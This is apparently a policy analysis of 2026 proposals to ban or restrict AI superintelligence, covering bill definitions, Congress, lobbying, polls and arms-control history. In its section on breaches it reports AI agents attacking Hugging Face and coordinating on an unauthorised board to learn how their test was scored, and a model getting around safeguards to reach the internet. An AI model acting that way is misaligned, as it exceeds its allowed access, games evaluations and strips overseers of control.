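The wording of the American definition changed during September. In the summary that accompanied the first announcement, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

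An existing model could plausibly meet that test. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Leading models can also write software, translate between dozens of languages and answer medical questions. They still make mistakes that most people would not, but the test in the summary covers a broad range of tasks rather than all of them.

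The answer also depends on which humans the models are compared with. If the standard is an average adult, several models on sale today would probably be illegal, and the new agency would have to supervise their destruction. Far fewer would be illegal if the standard is the best specialist in each field.

Other bills use different thresholds. According to BillTrack50, a Senate bill on AI and national defence uses almost the same test to define AGI, which most researchers consider a lower level than superintelligence. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, which PauseAI US volunteers promoted at PauseCon, adds two more features, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

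| Proposal | Term | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 3 September summary | Artificial superintelligence | Match or exceed humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or disempower humanity |
| Same act, 23 September release | Artificial superintelligence | Exceed humans across most domains, or destroy or disempower humanity |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Artificial superintelligence | Match or exceed humans across most domains, work alone for long periods and potentially modify itself to escape control |
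| Senate defence bill | AGI | Potentially match or exceed humans across most cognitive tasks |
| British kill-switch amendment | Superintelligence | Compromise national security, escape oversight and upset international stability, all autonomously |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Artificial superintelligence system | Seriously damage British security by defeating the authorities |

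The later American wording makes it harder to argue that a current model is already illegal, because matching humans is no longer enough. But someone must still decide what counts as a domain. AI would do better on a list that counts mathematics, programming and translation separately than on one that gives more weight to running a business or raising a child.

The bill would leave many such judgements to the new department and its scientific advisers. Its supporters can point out that laws often do this. For example, Congress requires medicines to be safe and effective, and the Food and Drug Administration decides what evidence proves it. That is a good defence of the approval system, since a company can wait for a decision before it sells anything, but a weaker defence of the criminal ban. A developer cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do, but could go to prison for building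 the wrong one, and American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid.

The department could largely solve this problem by publishing measurable limits in advance, such as an amount of training compute or a score on a named test. Congress would need to give it that power explicitly, because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended the rule that courts must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

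The British definition avoids the comparison with humans but is also difficult to test. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July defeated a company's security, but that does not show that they could defeat the police or the armed forces. Prosecutors could not let a system try, so they would have to prove its ability another way. They would probably rely on the rules about precursor skills, which they could test in a laboratory.

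### Narrower measures

Most AI proposals in Congress are much less ambitious. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), like Sobel's amendment, is a measure for shutting down dangerous AI. A shutdown power leaves companies free to keep building more capable models, so they can accept it more easily than a ban. But it helps only if someone notices the danger in time and can still reach the system. Campaigners who believe that a superintelligence would hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere have little reason to rely on a shutdown power.

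The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require testing instead. It would place the evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, which already manages the national nuclear laboratories. The programme would also have to produce a plan for oversight, with proposals for monitoring computer hardware and cloud services. A government that later wanted a pause would need much of the same information.

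Even modest bills can stall. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that Senator Amy Klobuchar's bill against deceptive AI-generated election material had not moved beyond introduction by August. But a bill to let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue passed the Senate in January. That bill addressed harm to an identifiable group of people and did not threaten the main business of the large AI companies.

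Klobuchar, a Democrat, has also held talks on AI legislation with Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. In the current Congress, Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which received the AI Risk Evaluation Act, and Thune, as majority leader, largely decides which bills reach the Senate floor. A narrow bill with their support would have a far better chance of passing than the Sanders-Casar ban, which has no known Republican sponsor.

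Federal pre-emption of state laws is likely to be part of any such bargain. Companies want one national set of rules, and Cruz championed the proposal that the Senate heavily rejected in July 2025. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress or a court can override them. Supporters of regulation could accept pre-emption in exchange for strong federal standards. But if those standards were weak, campaigners would lose the option of working through states such as California, which already has a law calling for independent oversight of AI companies.

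Some people who worry about superintelligence don't support the Sanders-Casar bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". He has also called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, so he objects to this bill rather than to any international limit on AI.

### What the midterms change

Sanders gave his "national emergency" speech in the Senate on 2 December and plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027. Every unfinished bill lapses when the new Congress begins on 3 January, so he would have to start again with new cosponsors.

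The elections on 3 November determine which party controls each chamber. The majority party chooses the committee chairs and can hold hearings, demand documents from companies and bring bills to a vote. If Democrats controlled even one chamber, it would be easier to get the bill a hearing, though many Democrats may prefer milder rules. Campaigners will also have to brief new members and start again wherever a sympathetic member or aide has left.

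The elections do not change the president, whose term runs until January 2029. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he has favoured voluntary measures such as the White House Accord. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes another voluntary measure, a June order that lets developers choose to share models with the government before release.

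Congress could override a Trump veto of a ban only with two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Neither party has held that many Senate seats since the 1960s. Most bills also need 60 senators to end debate before the Senate can pass them. A ban therefore needs either many Republican votes or a change of mind by Trump. Sanders hopes Trump will change his mind, and points out that Ronald Reagan, an arch-conservative, negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev.

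A narrow measure has more ways to become law. Its supporters could, for example, attach it to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Ten House members from both parties had already asked their leaders in September to speed up pending AI oversight bills. The Sanders-Casar ban may have more influence on the next presidential election. Possible Democratic candidates have begun to publish AI plans, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced his the day before Sanders and Casar released their text.

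### Which provisions came from campaigners

ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* states that the group wrote it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The definition that Pinsent Masons quotes from the British bill Sobel introduced is almost identical to the one in ControlAI's draft. ControlAI also worked with Sobel on the kill-switch amendment.

Campaigners also clearly influenced an earlier Sanders bill. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would stop new data centre construction until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. A draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes FLI's 2023 pause letter and its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Sanders's office was therefore using the campaigns' arguments at least five months before it announced the ban.

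The evidence that ControlAI influenced the ban itself is weaker. ControlAI had shared a draft bill with congressional offices, and the Sanders-Casar bill resembles ControlAI's British draft. Both ban superintelligence, restrict "precursors" and require the government to seek an international ban. Both also target weapons design, deception and AI that develops new AI. The word "precursor" is the most suggestive similarity, since it is not an obvious choice for a legislator who had never seen ControlAI's work. But campaigners and congressional staff read many of the same researchers, which could also explain the similarities, and the sponsors' announcements do not credit ControlAI with any of the text.

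Other parts probably came from elsewhere. The phrase "match or exceed" was already in the 2025 AI Risk Evaluation Act, so Sanders's staff could have borrowed it from there. ControlAI's British draft does not include the cabinet department or the corporate death penalty. It gives most of the new powers to the home secretary and punishes companies with fines.

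## Public opinion, industry influence and AI incidents as rival explanations

A bill's wording can show who helped write it, but not why a legislator proposed it in September 2026 rather than a year earlier. ControlAI had been briefing lawmakers since 2024. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations, employees of the largest AI companies asked the government for help slowing down, and candidates for Congress faced voters who distrusted AI. Any of these could have prompted legislators to act, even if they had never met a campaigner.

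### The order of events

| 2026 | Campaigns | AI companies | Legislators and governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–May | London march, PauseCon, MIRI's draft treaty | | UK rejects a moratorium; Sanders introduces a data centre moratorium |
| June | | Company heads ask Congress for safeguards | |
| July | | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face (11–13); staff sign "Pacing the Frontier" (28); Anthropic discloses breaches (30) | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act (23) |
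| 1–11 September | | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic; OpenAI calls for binding rules (9) | Sanders and Casar announce their ban (3); Sobel introduces his bill (8) |
| 12–30 September | FLI hosts the Pro-Human Assembly (15) | Amodei calls for a slowdown (12) | Senator Elizabeth Warren backs a pause (16); Trump and six executives sign an accord (29) |
| November | Rallies in San Francisco and London | Anthropic and OpenAI propose limits (30) | Democrats win control of Congress (3) |
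| Early December | Irreplaceable campaigns for a halt | | Sanders calls AI a national emergency (2) |

The order of events rules out some explanations. The Hugging Face attack came too late to explain Sanders's data centre bill, a draft of which already quoted FLI's letters, or the 125 British signatures ControlAI had already collected. The company proposals of 30 November cannot explain the September bills, but companies had asked for regulation before. In early June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI asked Congress for safeguards against AI-designed biological weapons (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). Days later, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

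The order of events between mid-July and mid-September is much less useful for identifying causes, because so much happened within ten weeks. The causes may also have worked together. Da Rui and Fournes expected a pause to need a triggering event as well as organised voters. The Pittsburgh coalition got its longer meeting with a congressional aide because it already had a contact there when the attack happened. If a bill needed both a ready draft and a frightening event, it makes little sense to give each a percentage of the credit.

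The contents of the bills are better evidence of what prompted them than their dates. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. Their bill would ask a federal standards agency to develop ways of finding and controlling AI agents, so the attack explains it well.

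The attack explains the Sanders-Casar ban less well. A break-in by existing agents is a good reason to improve security, but it does not lead naturally to a permanent ban on superintelligence and a search for international agreements. Campaigners had been asking for both before the attack. It is harder to tell whether the attack prompted the AI Kill Switch Act. Its sponsors introduced it three days after OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. Bills usually take longer than that to draft, so the sponsors had probably started earlier.

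In Britain the attack did not change the government's answer. Ministers had rejected a moratorium in January, and in September they rejected a ban.

### The Hugging Face attack and other breaches

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

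Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the first of them in April. In September an OpenAI model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI responded by delaying training of its most powerful models, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

These incidents gave legislators examples of victims outside the laboratory, which most briefings lack. They also made loss of control easier to explain, since a politician can understand a break-in without understanding how a model works. But they are weak evidence that superintelligence would kill everyone. A legislator could reasonably conclude that companies need to secure their tests better and report accidents faster, and never consider a pause. The damage was also small compared with a national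 disaster. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, no incident the leading laboratories had recently disclosed had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

### Warnings from inside the companies

In the statement "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). They asked for much less than FLI's 2023 letter, which had demanded an immediate halt, but politicians could not easily dismiss them as outsiders who misunderstood the technology.

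Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, went further when he resigned in early September. He wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. His post spread widely and added to the alarm over the breaches.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, partly because progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Sanders and Casar had announced their ban nine days earlier, so the essay did not prompt it. It may have encouraged Warren, who backed a pause on advanced AI four days after it appeared. But it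 failed to persuade the Republicans who mattered most. Trump dismissed the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

The companies' proposals became more detailed on 30 November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation alongside the delays Anthropic had imposed on itself. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei wanted compulsory risk assessments, outside evaluators inside the companies and government power to halt development of a model too powerful to contain. He also urged Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to train its successors. Anthropic itself waits 14 days. He acknowledged that even Anthropic's six-week training delay was a substantial sacrifice when American rivals are rarely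 more than a few months apart.

Amodei still rejects the pause that campaigners want. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from the technology and thinks companies can build it safely. Casar replied that laws were better than blog posts and renewed his call for a ban.

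In a separate essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the limits could change as safety techniques improve, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

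OpenAI would base these thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and so, unlike compute, reflects the model's performance. But scores depend on the choice of text and on how each model divides it into tokens, so regulators would need a common test. Even fairly small models predict text better than people do, so perplexity is a poor measure of how far a system has surpassed human abilities in general.

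*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day. The leading ideas in Congress resemble the companies' requests more than the campaigns'. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and transparency rules. OpenAI had asked for several of these in September. This suggests that the companies influenced the mainstream bills considerably, though academics and think tanks had recommended similar measures for years.

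### What voters want

American voters are worried about AI, but the most recent polls do not show how many want to ban any of it. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI had been developing "too fast". NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll at the November elections said AI would harm society more than help it. Someone who answers "too fast" may want a ban on superintelligence, a safety test or more time to retrain for a new job.

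Regulation is more popular than prohibition. In a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned in Britain in January 2025, 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% wanted to outlaw "smarter-than-human" AI. Advocates may choose questions that favour their cause, so both figures could be too high. The gap between them is more informative, because the same people answered both questions.

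FLI's 2025 American survey is harder to interpret. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The combined figure does not show how many wanted a permanent ban. Gallup asked about a milder trade-off that year, in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American technological leadership. In that survey, 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

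In Pew Research Center surveys, 52% of Americans in 2023 and 50% in 2025 said they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. Because opinion was already negative in 2023, it cannot by itself explain why legislators acted in 2026. Voters may have started to care more about the issue, or legislators may have started to notice their concern.

Evidence on how highly voters rank AI is mixed. *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation) cites exit polling in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. However, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), published just before the election, said voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Both can be true, because people often call an issue important when asked about it directly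 but choose the cost of living when they have to pick from a list.

The exit poll question also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their electricity bills. Voters in 43 cities chose to restrict data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas used unease about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents. This anger explains a moratorium on data centre construction better than it explains a treaty on superintelligence, because a new member who won on electricity prices could satisfy those voters without mentioning extinction.

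### Lobbyists and election money

Industry lobbying has grown much faster than the campaigns. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists. The US Chamber of Commerce used 91 of them, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55. When each lobbyist is counted once per client, companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the total. The campaign group ControlAI began its American work with just over one full-time-equivalent employee.

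The count of lobbyists by Public Citizen, which supports regulation, makes the opposition look larger than it is. It includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once in the year, including people who worked for hospitals and shops. It doesn't measure how much they spent or what they wanted. Still, the numbers help explain why Congress has passed so little regulation, since opponents can stop a bill at any of several stages.

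The companies' disagreements also reached the elections through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. The fundraising totals below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and the spending figures and election results come from NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
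|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Main backers | Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half the money |
| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

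Leading the Future had the better record mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its riskier choices often lost. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* describes the defeat of Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Leading the Future and Public First competed most directly in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, lost although Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. One primary cannot show whether the money made a difference, because voters had many other reasons to choose between the candidates.

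The threat of spending may influence legislators more than the spending itself. Cryptocurrency companies used the same approach in 2024 through a super PAC called Fairshake, which gained a fearsome reputation. But Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues that there is only weak evidence that it swung elections. By November 2026 the threat from Leading the Future had probably faded. Brockman had withdrawn a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and both networks had largely stayed out of contested general elections.

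A win for Public First does not necessarily advance a pause, because its largest donor, Anthropic, wants stricter rules but opposes a pause. Some of its candidates may support a pause anyway, but the voters who elected them did not necessarily endorse one.

### Regulatory capture and the White House Accord

Some critics say the companies ask for rules to protect themselves from competitors, which is known as regulatory capture. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has raised this concern about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), companies that keep their models closed could benefit if regulators made open ones harder to release. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that the companies seemed to want barriers to entry. He called this "moat digging",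 as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports.

Anthropic's private draft bill gives some support to both sides of this argument. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind it would cover only developers that build very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Most start-ups would therefore avoid the cost of complying, which counts against the charge of regulatory capture.

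But the draft would override some state laws and make it hard to block a model, because the government would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Amodei's November essay was less favourable to the industry. He argued that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

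The dispute over motives is hard to settle. A compulsory waiting period would slow both Anthropic and its rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was already winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and questions whether the industry should police itself. Brockman helped fund the campaign against strict regulation and later co-wrote OpenAI's call for limits. He may have changed his mind, or may want limits only on terms that suit OpenAI. Either way, the companies' influence will probably push Congress away from a pause and towards rules that the leading developers can meet.

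The White House Accord of 29 September could make even those rules less likely. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with Trump. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but it is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Legislators who want to avoid a vote on regulation can point worried constituents to the accord. Debate in Congress continued, however, and AP reported in December that several regulatory bills and drafts, some bipartisan, had circulated in the preceding weeks.

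### Protest and the Pro-Human Assembly

Protests could have influenced legislators even where campaigners never got a meeting. Wouters and Walgrave tested this in *Demonstrating Power* (2017) by showing Belgian national and regional representatives television news reports about a demonstration and varying the protesters' numbers, unity, commitment and respectability. Politicians who saw a large and united protest gave the issue more importance, moved closer to the protesters' position and said they were more likely to act. The experiment measured opinions and intentions immediately after a short report, so it does not show whether the politicians later acted.

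The AI protests of 2026 were weak on the two qualities that mattered most, size and unity. They drew hundreds of people at most, and the movement is divided over tactics, as the split between PauseAI and PauseAI US shows. Irreplaceable, a new group, may draw larger crowds. It has started a campaign costing at least $1 million, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development.

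Hunger strikes and blockades may work differently, by changing how people see the rest of the movement. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg described fictional animal rights and climate groups to online participants. Support for a moderate group rose when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, which made the moderate group seem less extreme. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

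On this evidence, Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI look more reasonable. But people would have to tell the two organisations apart, which is difficult when their names are similar and activists move between them. The participants were also members of the public rather than legislators, and a legislator who fears association with lawbreakers may avoid the whole movement.

The Pro-Human Assembly, which FLI hosted in Washington on 15 September, also made a small movement look broader. Several hundred people came. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that both Sanders and Steve Bannon called for stronger oversight of AI. Bannon had signed FLI's Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, so his concern predates the Hugging Face attack. Their agreement makes it harder for either party to dismiss AI oversight as the other's issue, and some Republicans have since joined Democrats in proposing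 measures to slow AI. But Bannon holds no office, and the Sanders-Casar bill has no known Republican sponsor.

They also disagreed about what the government should do. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon thought Congress would be too slow and wanted Trump to take executive action. He also wanted to cut China off from American chips. That could give Xi a reason to refuse the treaty Sanders wants, or Trump could offer to restore access in return for Xi's signature.

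## How past arms-control treaties came about and what campaigns contributed

The treaty that Sanders wants Trump to negotiate with Xi would resemble the arms-control agreements that Washington and Moscow reached during the Cold War. Public campaigns helped bring about some of those agreements, though they were better at getting governments to start talks than at deciding the terms. The United States, Russia and China never joined the two treaties that campaigners did most to shape.

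In the table, "leading powers" means those three countries plus Britain and France. Russia includes the Soviet Union before 1991. The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement, because diplomats often discussed a subject for years before formal talks began.

| Treaty | From talks to entry into force | Verification | Leading powers | Role of public campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1958–1963, 5 years | Each side's own monitoring | US, Russia and Britain joined; France and China did not | Large: protests about fallout made testing a priority |
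| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1965–1970, 5 years | International inspections in states without nuclear weapons | All five, but France and China only in 1992 | Small |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1969–1975, 6 years | None | All five, but France and China only in 1984 | Small, though individual scientists mattered |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1981–1988, 6½ years | On-site inspections for 13 years | US and Russia, until the US withdrew in 2019 | Disputed |
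| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980–1997, 17 years | Routine and short-notice inspections | All five | Small; chemical companies supported it |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1994 to now, not in force | Global sensor network; inspections once in force | Britain and France ratified; US and China only signed; Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 | Moderate |
| Landmine ban | 1996–1999, 2½ years | Reports by the parties, no permanent inspectors | Britain and France joined; US, Russia and China did not | Central |
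| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2017–2021, 4 years | International inspections of civilian nuclear sites | None | Central |

If talks on AI began in 2027 and took five years, the treaty would enter into force in 2032, after the date by which ControlAI warns superintelligence could arrive. Governments can move faster in a crisis. American, Soviet and British negotiators agreed on the 1963 test ban in less than two weeks, but they had already spent nearly five years discussing the subject and had just lived through the Cuban missile crisis.

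### Protesters and experts

Fear of radioactive fallout drove the first large campaign against nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred other ideas, such as sharing civilian nuclear technology. Knopf (2018) concludes in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* that protests in the United States and abroad convinced the Eisenhower administration to prioritize ending nuclear tests.

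The talks then stalled over inspections. American officials wanted to visit Soviet sites to check whether tremors came from earthquakes or underground explosions, but the Soviet government would accept only a few visits a year. Negotiators solved the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. The treaty ended most of the fallout, but the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Negotiators on AI could make a similar compromise by restricting large data centres, which rivals can see from space, and leaving research into better algorithms alone.

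Experts with access to officials sometimes achieved more than crowds did. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson pressed his former colleague Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, for the United States to give up biological weapons, and Nixon renounced them in November 1969. Meselson had an easier task than ControlAI does, since many American officers already doubted that the weapons were useful. *The emergence of cooperation* argues that a community of American specialists developed the ideas behind nuclear arms control and helped spread them internationally.

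### The nuclear freeze campaign

In 1979 many American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, urged them to demand that both countries stop. Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that she told them most Americans would then agree with them. Pause campaigners similarly answer questions about China by proposing a treaty.

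The nuclear freeze campaign grew from local votes. In November 1980, 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on a freeze backed it. The organisers wanted to attract moderate voters, so they put their headquarters in St Louis and turned down offers of space from East Coast peace groups. In June 1982 nearly a million people demonstrated in New York. That autumn, voters in nine of ten states approved a freeze, in ballots that covered about a third of the American electorate. Support averaged 72% in polls in 1983.

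The White House took the nuclear freeze campaign seriously. Robert McFarlane, later national security adviser, led a group of officials from several departments and sent them around the country to argue against a freeze. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union controlled it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in spring 1983, but the Republican-controlled Senate defeated a similar one. Reagan won re-election in 1984 against a Democratic Party that had endorsed the freeze, and he never negotiated one.

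Historians disagree about whether the freeze campaign changed Reagan's policy in other ways. Wittner thinks it had a dramatic effect. Shortly after senators announced a freeze resolution in 1982, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983, during large protests in America and Europe, he told his secretary of state that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner adds that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev often met Western campaigners and adopted several of their proposals.

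Knopf, who took part in the freeze movement as a student, argues more modestly that the campaign led Reagan to open talks earlier than planned and to prepare proposals faster, but that campaigns had little influence on the details once serious negotiations began. Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, also found a statistical link between protest and American decisions to seek strategic arms control. During the freeze debate itself, The New Leader's *Nuclear Arms Control* predicted that the White House might have to enter talks before it was ready.

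In a review of Stephanie Freeman's book *Dreams for a Decade*, Griffith (2025) gives campaigners less credit, pointing out that Reagan rejected the freeze and sent hundreds of new missiles to Western Europe, which he later traded for the removal of Soviet ones. Reagan also had a military reason to sign the INF Treaty, because the Soviet missiles threatened Western bases. William Knoblauch, whose book is reviewed in *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War* (2018), does not think protesters forced Reagan into arms control, but he does not dismiss them as ineffective.

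The order of events favours Knopf. Reagan proposed eliminating both sides' intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, before the freeze campaign had won any statewide vote. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* describes how West European governments, which faced large protests of their own, had been pressing Reagan to resume talks since early that year. The American campaign had faded by the time Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987. Gorbachev did credit antiwar groups with influencing his thinking, but he said this to an American newspaper when he had good reason to please the Western public.

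If Knopf is right, a pause campaign might persuade Trump and Xi to begin talks but would have little influence on the result. Getting talks started would still be a considerable achievement for the movement, since its marches have drawn hundreds of people.

### Treaties without the main military powers

The landmine campaign got the text it wanted because supportive governments negotiated a ban without needing their opponents' agreement. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Governments were already discussing mines in a forum that worked by consensus, so a single state could block a ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to sign a ban treaty by the end of the following year. Negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds majority to adopt the text. American officials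 asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. The conference refused, and the United States did not join the treaty.

The ban still changed what states did. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and the United States largely stopped using antipersonnel mines even though it never joined. But that restraint has weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States approved sending these mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty because they fear Russia.

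The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons followed the same strategy. From 2013 sympathetic governments held conferences on what a nuclear war would do to people, and in July 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning the weapons. According to Knopf, its supporters knew that no nuclear-armed state or formal ally of one would join, but they hoped the treaty would strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons. Knopf speculates that the conferences may have reduced the danger more than the treaty did, at least in the short run, by teaching diplomats about the consequences of nuclear war. There is little sign that the treaty has reduced any arsenal, and China's has grown considerably since 2017.

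A ban that the main powers don't join works better for landmines than it would for superintelligence. A state that gives up mines makes its own land safer, whatever its rivals do. If superintelligence threatens everyone, a treaty among states that aren't building it offers little protection while American and Chinese companies keep developing it. Such a treaty could still matter if it included the few countries that make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, since they could refuse to supply developers elsewhere.

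### When inspections reveal too much

Arms races are expensive, and both sides would often be better off if they agreed to stop. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that they do not because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose secrets that help a rival attack or win an arms race. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but a state can calm that fear by letting inspectors in.

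Their model has one state that could arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discount they apply to future payoffs, the first state will obey a deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value the deal creates for the two states compared with its collapse. G is what the cheater gains from success compared with being punished, and k is what the attempt costs. The left side is the largest reward the cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

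Suppose S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. If a secret attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period, the monitor needs an 11% chance of detecting it. The required chance of detection rises to 38% if the chance of success is 20%, and to 71% if it is 30%. These figures are invented, but they show why states demand much closer monitoring of a weapon that a rival could build quickly.

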